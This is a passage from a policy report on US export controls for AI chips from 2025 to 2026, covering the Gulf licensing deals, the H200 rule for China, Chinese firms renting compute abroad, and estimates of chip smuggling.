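American companies will run or rent much of this capacity. G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, according to G42 (2025). Microsoft operates its own data centers in the UAE. Amazon planned to launch a cloud project in Saudi Arabia in 2026, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October program are for an unnamed American customer.

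The conditions on Emirati companies predate the Trump administration. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement, developed with the US and Emirati governments, on physical and cyber security, export controls, data protection and know-your-customer checks. G42 also removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft took a seat on G42's board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

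The Commerce Department said the November 2025 approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". But BIS was still "engaging" with G42 and Humain about those requirements when it announced the approvals, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. License terms are normally confidential, whereas outsiders could read every condition in the Diffusion Rule before any company had to meet it.

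In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its Emirati clusters. American officials could use it to confirm that nobody was accessing the chips in breach of US export rules. Helberg called the system unprecedented, and it goes well beyond a promise in a license application. But its value depends on what the rules forbid, and renting chips to most Chinese companies was still lawful at the time. Unless G42's license terms were stricter than the general rules, the system could have worked as intended without flagging such a customer.

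Helberg also testified that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. Senate Banking Democrats cite contrary press reports that American intelligence had found G42 supplying technology China used to improve its missiles, and that G42's Chinese holdings had moved to a new investment firm rather than being sold. Those reports mostly concern conduct before the 2025 licenses. They are a reason to want inspections, but they don't show that anyone has misused the newly licensed chips. Helberg's assurance doesn't rule out misuse, since it comes from the government that made the deal.

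### The July 2026 exemption

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for most of the companies in the Emirati deal. It moved the country from D:4, the group it associates with missile proliferation, to A:5, a group of NATO members and other allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The Emirates are the only member of A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

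The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, fourteen months after the Commerce Department disowned it. BIS simply enforced it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Moving the Emirates to A:5 would therefore have freed every buyer there. BIS chose to keep enforcing the requirement in the Emirates, with exemptions for a list of approved recipients:

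- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and Core42, its cloud business, until April 6, 2027

Every end user of the chips and the company that finally receives them must be on the list. Others can apply to join, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Licenses for companies like G42 had been contentious inside the administration, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement left no room for that debate.

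The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave two main reasons for the change: the UAE's support for American operations against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion of American technology. It also reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI spending with investments in the United States. Military help and investment may well be worth rewarding, but neither makes restricted customers less likely to use chips in Abu Dhabi.

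The expiry date gives Washington leverage. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply for approval again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by TNW. G42 declined to comment. American ownership would give American courts more power over the company, though it would still need to check its customers. In the meantime, lenders will hesitate to finance a data center that takes years to pay off when its owner may lose access to new chips within months.

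### Promoting exports of complete AI systems

The administration also wanted a way to sell American AI to countries that had not negotiated a deal. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data center equipment, cloud services, AI models, security and applications. The government picks the best proposals and supports them with diplomacy and federal loans, guarantees or investment. The companies still need any export licenses that BIS requires.

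Package deals, in which an American cloud company installs the chips and runs them for a foreign government, appeal to export officials as well as salesmen. They let BIS hold a company within its reach responsible for the customers, whereas a shipment of servers alone leaves that responsibility to a local buyer.

The program can be credited with little by mid-2026, and the Gulf agreements, the biggest deals of the period, came before it. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarizes a June 2026 workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on how American AI was spreading abroad. Many participants doubted that the government had the capacity or the plans for a complex export strategy. Its main financing bodies, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, were hard to use well for this purpose.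 The summary also reports that market forces were driving most of this spread, and that buyers were drawn to American technology by its quality but put off by unpredictable American policy.

The workshop memo suggests that government support would help most in strategically important countries that have no natural market. Those are also the countries least able to bargain for assured access to chips. The Emirates could offer money, energy and military bases, and the memo mentions India's data and Brazil's energy as similar assets, but a country with nothing Washington particularly wants has little to offer in exchange.

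### The January 2026 rule for China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP of 15,832, but has more and faster memory. Its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China.

American law prohibits the government from charging for export licenses. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips may have been the way around this. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the tariff applies only if they enter the United States on their way to China. The new license rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026, ensures that they do by covering only exports from the United States and requiring a laboratory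 in the United States to test the chips first.

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), moved BIS from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still needed BIS's approval to ship. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, exceeds the first.

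An applicant then has to show that the sale will not hurt American buyers. The total TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed 50 percent of the total for the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Past sales count, so the allowance does not shrink when American customers move to newer chips. The limit also appears to apply to each product separately, which would give a company with two eligible chips two allowances.

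The supply condition looks much stricter. Sales to China must not delay any American order for any of the company's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Read literally, the condition could block nearly every sale to China during a shortage. But applicants may take "normal lead times" into account, and a long wait can count as normal when every customer has to wait.

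The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, which should be enough to catch chips that are more powerful than labeled, since all chips of one model have the same design.

The conditions on use are the most relevant to cloud companies:

- The Chinese recipient must describe how it checks its customers and must keep out military users, weapons programs and organizations on the Entity List, including those that would use the chips remotely.
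- The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries, or with parent companies there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

These terms show that BIS could regulate renting through a license for the chips well before the remote-access rule of November 2026. But a public cloud would find them hard to meet. One in Shanghai would have to name the customers who will use its H200s before it gets the chips, yet its customers change constantly, and nearly all of them are Chinese. ByteDance, buying for its own use, could comply far more easily. In either case, BIS would struggle to verify compliance afterwards, because it cannot inspect a Chinese data center without Beijing's cooperation.

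The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. For example, Alibaba could get an individual review for H200s in Beijing but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia. This reverses the advice of Egan and Heim, who preferred to keep chips outside China, where somebody can cut off the customer's access.

### Beijing's resistance to American chips

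China's government did not welcome the chips. It had already discouraged purchases of the H20. Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 in the summer of 2025 and agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue, but China's internet regulator summoned the company over the chip's alleged security risks. The regulator reportedly later told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for their market. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

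The H200 is a much better product, and Chinese companies wanted it. In January 2026, news outlets reported that customs officers were refusing H200s. Later that month, they reported that Beijing was letting a few large technology companies buy some. In February Nvidia told investors that the United States had approved small amounts for Chinese customers. The company had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would allow the imports. In late 2026 it was still forecasting no data center sales to China.

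Beijing has fairly clear reasons to limit purchases of the H200. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers need revenue to develop better chips, and they lose sales when Alibaba buys H200s instead. Washington can also tax the supply one month and stop it the next, which makes it risky for a national industry to depend on it. The policy leaves Chinese developers with less computing power at home, but they can make up some of the loss by renting abroad.

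Few H200s reached China in the first months of the rule, but the rule's conditions did little to cause this. Nobody learned whether the customer checks would work for hundreds of thousands of chips. If Beijing changes its mind, the number of chips that reach China will depend on how BIS interprets the supply condition and on what the two governments want from each other at the time.

### Licenses and fixed caps compared

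The Gulf deals allowed far more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have. The rule would have limited all licensed buyers in the Emirates to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027. A single approval gave G42 35,000 GB300s, which have a TPP of 2.1 billion if each chip counts as one processor. That is more than two and a half times the whole country's allocation. G42 could have gotten more under the old rule by becoming a national validated end user (VEU), but its limit at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.6 billion. The 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement would add 6 billion annually, more than a national VEU's cumulative limit for 2027.

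The difference is even greater for hyperscalers. The 7 percent limit on their compute in any one country is gone, and since July 2026 Microsoft and Oracle have been able to import as many chips into the Emirates as they can buy and power. CoreWeave has to ask for approval because it is not one of the eight companies favored by the policy that replaced the Diffusion Rule. The earlier rule, which critics called a gift to the hyperscalers, at least offered every company the same published terms.

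Unlike a cap, a license can set different conditions for each operator. BIS can require one to remove Huawei equipment, another to let American officials watch its clusters, and a third to turn away certain customers. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, let American officials watch its clusters, and may yet sell itself to Americans. No quota would have led it to do this, which is good evidence for the diplomatic case for bargaining. The commercial case is that countries will build AI with or without American chips, and the United States gains income and influence if they use American ones. Helberg told Congress that the United States wants to export them. This argument is stronger in the Gulf, where buyers chose Nvidia over Huawei, than in China, where the government is trying to replace Nvidia whatever Washington allows.

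The strongest objection is that officials can trade security conditions for something else. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats point out that an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, four days before the inauguration. Senate Banking Democrats argue that this raises the possibility of "pay to play". Helberg rejected the suggestion, and no investigation has found improper conduct by anyone involved. But secret terms make such suspicions hard to dispel, because G42 cannot show that it met a published standard and can point only to a decision by officials who had many reasons to say yes.

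Officials can withdraw license terms as quickly as they can improve them. Participants in the Stanford workshop observed that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that an American decision to block access to one of Anthropic's models had strengthened fears of a "kill switch". Each time the United States uses its leverage, it gives customers a reason to look for another supplier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the Gulf for a different reason. They think the countries that host AI data centers will shape how people use AI, and they would rather the United States build with other democracies.

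Bargaining also works only with companies that need a license. G42 accepted American monitoring because BIS could refuse it chips. BIS could not make that threat to a cloud company in Malaysia, which in mid-2026 still needed no license.

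## Chinese firms renting chips abroad, 2025 to 2026

Cloud providers in Malaysia and similar countries were still free to rent chips to Chinese companies, which rented heavily. By the autumn of 2026, these companies were renting Nvidia's newest chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and Australia, with total computing power probably equal to that of a million H100s. This was lawful until November 2026. In the contracts journalists documented, a company that needed no license bought the chips and kept them in its own data center, and a customer in China used them over the internet.

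### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the company was using in Jakarta, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts. The chips passed through two companies on the way:

1. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. According to PC Gamer, Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.
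2. Aivres built them into 32 racks of 72 chips each and sold the racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million.
3. Indosat kept the racks in Jakarta and rented their computing power to INF Tech.

Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. Aivres did export the racks, but Indonesia was not among the countries where AI chips needed a license, and Indosat was not a Chinese company. The last step was a rental, which BIS had not treated as an export since 2009.

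Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for them, according to Fudzilla. Aivres, the American seller, therefore knew who would use the chips before it shipped them. This made no difference because the license requirement depended on who received the chips. Such knowledge would have mattered a great deal under most export rules.

### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

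Datasection, a Japanese company, moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024 (Benzinga, 2025). A year later it had deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a large part of them. Datasection planned its Sydney cluster around B300s, although some accounts call all 15,000 chips B200s, an older model.

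Datasection has never named Tencent. It sells through an intermediary, NauNau Japan, which accounted for 30.5 billion yen of its revenue in the year to March 2026, essentially all its AI infrastructure revenue, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. A cloud provider that checked only its direct customer would have found a company in Tokyo. Datasection knew more, since it described the final customer as one of the world's largest cloud companies.

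In July 2025 Datasection agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, backed by a three-year contract worth $406 million, according to a news report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The contract brings in about $135 million a year, enough to cover the price of the chips in two years. The remaining $134 million has to pay for electricity, the building and interest before Datasection makes a profit.

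That is about $3.09 per chip-hour, or $2,260 per chip each month. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in 2026 that a new American data center could expect much more, roughly $4,000 a month. Tencent may have paid more than Datasection received, because NauNau was the intermediary, and the chip shortage has worsened since. Still, these figures are not evidence that a Chinese customer had to pay much more because it was Chinese.

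The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, an Nvidia spokesperson said the rules allowed such clouds "by design" and that winning their business helped keep American technology in the lead.

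### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

ByteDance's contracts were much larger. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani, which is based in Singapore and operates only in Malaysia, buys the hardware from Nvidia. The text of AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes this correctly, but the headline wrongly names ByteDance as the buyer. If ByteDance had bought the chips, the seller would have needed a license that BIS would almost certainly have refused. Nvidia and US authorities confirmed that the arrangement complied with the rules, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026).

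At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 36,000 B200s would take about five weeks to do 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to keep training runs of that size away from Chinese renters. The cluster also exceeds what ByteDance could import. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) notes that H200 licenses for China are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, which would equal 75,000 H100s in processing power. Renting had no cap, and Aolani's B200s equal about 90,000 H100s.

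ByteDance also rents from Oracle, an American company, in the Malaysian state of Johor. That cluster may be larger than all the others described here, but its size is uncertain.

Alibaba's arrangements are less well documented. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, they usually sign long leases with operators who keep legal control of the hardware, and use Chinese chips to run finished models at home. This division makes sense because training needs thousands of fast chips in one place, but that place can be anywhere, while chatbot users want quick answers and their data may have to stay in China.

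### Who took the risk

Tencent's contracts with Datasection mostly last three years, with options to extend. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. A seven-year lease signed in 2025 runs until 2032, so both parties were betting that the US government would keep allowing chip rentals for years.

A long contract protects the chip owner if rental prices fall, because the customer has to keep paying the agreed rate. In exchange, the customer gets a guaranteed supply during a shortage. After the contract ends, the owner has old chips that may be worth little.

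It is harder to say who bears the risk of a new American rule, because that depends on whether the customer must still pay for chips it is no longer allowed to use. Events after November 2026 suggest that owners and lenders bore much of it. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. If Datasection had lost its customer after one year of the $406 million contract, it would have recovered only half of what it paid for the chips.

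Small cloud companies accepted this risk because a single large contract could turn them into serious businesses. Having a three-year customer allowed Datasection to finance $272 million of chips, which it could hardly have done on its record in marketing. By late 2025 its share price had risen nearly 185 percent that year. It planned to run more than 100,000 Nvidia chips eventually, and in May 2026 it agreed to buy another 5,080 B300s for $325 million. Its shares had already fallen from a summer peak by then, partly because traders feared it was investing too much.

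Few other customers could offer such contracts. A new cloud provider in Japan or Indonesia would struggle to attract OpenAI or Meta, which can choose among American providers. Tencent and ByteDance had plenty of money but could not get Blackwells in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* mentions many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, though nobody knows how many neoclouds agreed.

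Landlords had similar reasons. Tan expects the Southeast Asian colocation market to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A tenant who signs a lease that long makes a new building much easier to finance.

### How much compute Chinese companies rented

ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, INF Tech's chips equal about 5,800 H100s, Datasection's 15,000 chips equal 37,500, and Aolani's 36,000 chips equal 90,000, for a total of about 133,000. Estimates of all the chips Chinese firms rent abroad are five to ten times higher, or more, because most rentals are never reported in the news.

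ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI chips China had access to, by every route. For rentals, it listed the known and suspected clusters, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds them up. The median was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
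|---|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The multiplier is the weakest part of the rental estimate because nobody has observed the quantity it represents. The Oracle cluster in Johor is the largest uncertainty among the known sites. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

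A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from how much compute China's AI industry needs to train and run its models, and reached the same total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Neither analyst had seen the other's number. The agreement supports the total but is weak evidence about rentals, which could be much larger or smaller if another route made up the difference. The second analyst also warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

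King estimated an upper and a lower limit instead of a central figure. For the upper limit, King started with Epoch AI's estimate that chip makers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting the compute that American AI labs were using left about 11 million. After sorting through the sales to unidentified buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent. For the lower limit, King added up the rentals that journalists and other public sources had reported, and got 670,000.

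The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies could be using every chip on the market, so it is useful mainly for showing how little anyone can rule out. King thinks the real figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. That may be too low, because it doesn't account for contracts that reporters missed.

The newest estimate comes from a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz. According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), the report identifies six routes by which China gets compute and finds that about 87 percent of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centers outside the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of the remaining 13 percent, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026.

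Those figures give a rough estimate of China's total remote access. At 2.5 H100s per chip, ByteDance's American rentals are about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If they make up at least half of the 13 percent, the total is between 1.2 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But this estimate is very uncertain, because the center's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

| Estimate of rented compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Period |
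|---|---|---|---|
| King | 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | Early 2026 |
| ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Early 2026 |
| Implied by the Center for Technology and Statecraft | None | 1.2 to 2.3 million | End of 2026 |

The three estimates are more consistent than they appear. King counts reported rentals, and ChinaTalk adds an allowance for unreported ones. The center's estimate is for the end of 2026, by which time more clusters should have opened. New supply in this market grows about 2.5-fold a year, so rentals could easily double between the dates covered by the first two estimates and the end of 2026.

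King and ChinaTalk disagree more about how much compute China has without rentals. King writes that 670,000 rented chips would increase China's compute by over 60 percent, which implies that China has at most about 1.1 million of its own. ChinaTalk's estimates for the other three routes add up to 1.8 million, so its much larger rental estimate raises the total by only 56 percent. Smuggled chips probably explain part of the gap, and they are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that there are 660,000, well above ChinaTalk's median.

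Forecasts of China's chip acquisitions can omit rented chips. One forecast for 2026 put the total at the equivalent of 320,000 B300s (90 percent range 150,000 to 600,000), or about 800,000 H100-equivalents (375,000 to 1.5 million). It excluded rented chips because they do not change owners, but noted that the largest cluster shared by ByteDance and Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. A single rented cluster could therefore have equaled more than three-quarters of the chips China was expected to acquire that year.

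The forecast's weakest assumption was that legally imported H200s would make up about 60 percent of the total, since Beijing let few of them in. Without any H200s, the central estimate falls to about 320,000 H100-equivalents, which makes rentals even more important.

### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026 a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, brought out a model called Kimi K3, whose benchmark results came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department.

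A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia chips overseas. Its staff listed countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for export investigators because the companies using chips remotely were not breaking any rule.

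Kimi K3 is weaker evidence about chip rentals than its role in these events suggests. Stanciuc writes that the model showed Chinese companies could still reach Blackwells legally. But a strong model could equally have come from smuggled chips, chips that Moonshot bought before the rules tightened, or clever engineering on weaker hardware. The White House accusation combined a crime with a practice that was then legal. Kimi K3 did show that the controls had not kept Chinese developers far behind, and this was enough to make officials look harder at every route to the chips.

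The government's policy was inconsistent. The Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion, and President Trump had approved exports of the H200 to China. The government probably hesitated partly because China had shown it could retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted rare earth exports, and the two sides then suspended both measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

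Officials also doubted whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, because the powers Congress gave it centered on the movement of goods. Tan thought the doubt applied mainly to data centers in the United States. For foreign data centers, BIS could attach conditions to chip exports, as it had done in its January 2026 rule for H200s going to China.

### Whether renting defeated the chip controls

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. If Huang is right that the difference is small, blocking the sale of Blackwells to ByteDance while allowing Aolani to run 36,000 of them on its behalf had little effect on ByteDance beyond its choice of provider.

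By ChinaTalk's numbers, rentals increased China's compute by a little over half, to about an eighth of the world's. That is a large gap in the controls, but Chinese companies remained far behind American ones. They might have been much closer if they could also have bought as many chips as they liked.

Rentals probably mattered more for training than their share of the total suggests. Smuggled chips arrive in small lots, and Nvidia will not service a large cluster of them. A rented cluster in Johor has new chips, fast links and the manufacturer's support. There is evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance have been using such clusters for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could do this, because of signal delays to and from China, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so the distance to China hardly matters. A commenter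 on the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

Some opponents of cloud controls point out that individual contracts were small. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek trained V3, which alarmed Washington on release, on 2,048 H800s. INF Tech's cluster had more than twice the processing power of DeepSeek's and could have done the same training run in under three weeks. The argument also hardly applies to ByteDance, whose contracts were not small.

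Nvidia defends renting mainly by arguing that it keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. This is partly true, because a team that trains on Nvidia chips writes software for them and has less reason to fix problems with Huawei's chips. But ByteDance and Alibaba can rent Nvidia chips abroad for training while buying Chinese chips to run their models at home, so Chinese chip makers still get orders and experience. Renting also reduced the US government's leverage, since the Chinese government could be lukewarm about H200s partly because Chinese companies already had access to better chips.

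Egan and Heim preferred renting to exports because a provider can cut off a customer. Before November 2026, however, the provider was Indosat or Datasection, and neither had any reason to cut off its Chinese customers. The United States had sent them the chips without a license, and so without conditions. It could either write a new rule or ask them to stop. The use of foreign providers also undermines the argument that renting gives American intelligence agencies information about Chinese AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies collect information from American cloud providers, and Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries for that reason.

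Tan describes a cutoff as something the United States can use only once, and so worth saving until China's AI becomes more threatening. But waiting gives renters time to download more models, which they would keep after a cutoff. After news of the BIS review broke on August 7, any Chinese company with a cluster in Malaysia had more than three months to finish its training runs before the new rule came out.

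## Smuggled and diverted chips, 2024 to 2026

While ByteDance and Tencent lawfully rented chips in other countries, other Chinese buyers had restricted chips shipped into China without the required licenses. Estimates of this trade range from tens of thousands of chips a year to a total of a million or more, and all of them rely on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

### The estimate for 2024

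Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper, published by the think tank CNAS, draws on four kinds of evidence:

- Chinese companies have a long record of evading American export controls. Shipments of American chips from China to Russia, for example, rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions.
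- Chinese developers badly want American chips. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.
- Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and another an order worth $103 million.
- Grunewald and Fist found 132 advertisements for restricted chips and servers on three Chinese websites. Together these implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

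The first two points explain why smuggling happens but not how many chips are smuggled. The advertisements are weak evidence of quantity because some are probably fake, and Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy. Their estimate therefore depends mainly on the news reports.

Grunewald and Fist estimated a total from those reports by running a Monte Carlo simulation of two smuggling routes. In the first, many small vendors sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad. In the second, real cloud companies in other countries buy chips in bulk and pass some on to China. They then weighted the two routes by probability and combined them.

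The estimate for the first route assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Seventy vendors would sell about 14,000 chips a year if each sold 17 a month, and 840,000 if each sold 1,000. The result depends heavily on average sales per vendor, which nobody has measured.

Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is too strong because their model's range starts at 10,000. Elsewhere they call a total above 100,000 more likely than not, which fits their results better. In October 2023 they had put the chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024 at only 50%. New press reports led them to raise their central estimate about elevenfold.

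Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 percent). They also found that smuggled chips arrived within weeks and did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States. If so, the ban on shipments did little to raise costs for these buyers. But they also estimate that the profits from three smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget. Profits that large would normally require a substantial markup, so one of these findings may be wrong.

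### Later estimates

Grunewald's estimate for 2026 is lower, at about 20,000 B300-equivalents (range 2,000 to 100,000), or about 50,000 H100-equivalents (range 5,000 to 250,000) if each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. The ranges for 2024 and 2026 overlap so much that smuggling may not have declined. If it did, one possible reason is that Chinese companies could rent better chips legally.

SemiAnalysis has published a much larger figure. Its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's report *No Red Flags*. The number of chips depends on the model, because some models use more power than others. At the power use per chip of OpenAI's data center in Texas, 1.5 gigawatts would run more than 700,000 Blackwells, which have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. If the chips were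 all H100s, there would be about a million.

| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000, if most were H100s |
| Grunewald | Chips smuggled in 2026 | About 50,000 |
| ChinaTalk | All smuggled chips in China, early 2026 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | All smuggled chips | 660,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | Roughly 1 to 1.8 million |

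The estimates differ partly because each of Grunewald's figures covers one year, while SemiAnalysis's figure appears to be a running total. That probably does not explain the whole difference, because Grunewald's central estimates for 2024 and 2026 add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers would have needed to move at least 800,000 in 2025 to reach SemiAnalysis's total.

The definitions may also differ, since "restricted" chips could include A100s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally before the rules changed. SemiAnalysis tracks data centers and chip supply commercially, so it may know of purchases that no journalist has reported, whereas Grunewald extrapolates from public cases. The summary gives no period, range or method for the 1.5-gigawatt figure, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much smuggling happened in any one year.

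### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once part of the Chinese game company 7Road. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The authorities have not said how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

At the time, Megaspeed could lawfully have rented its chips to Chinese customers, but would have needed a license to move them to China. Its suppliers would also have needed licenses if they knew its ultimate parent was Chinese. The US government has been investigating both the company's ownership and possible smuggling, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

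The Commerce and Justice Departments described the investigation in a joint statement in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. In 2024, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating.
2. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
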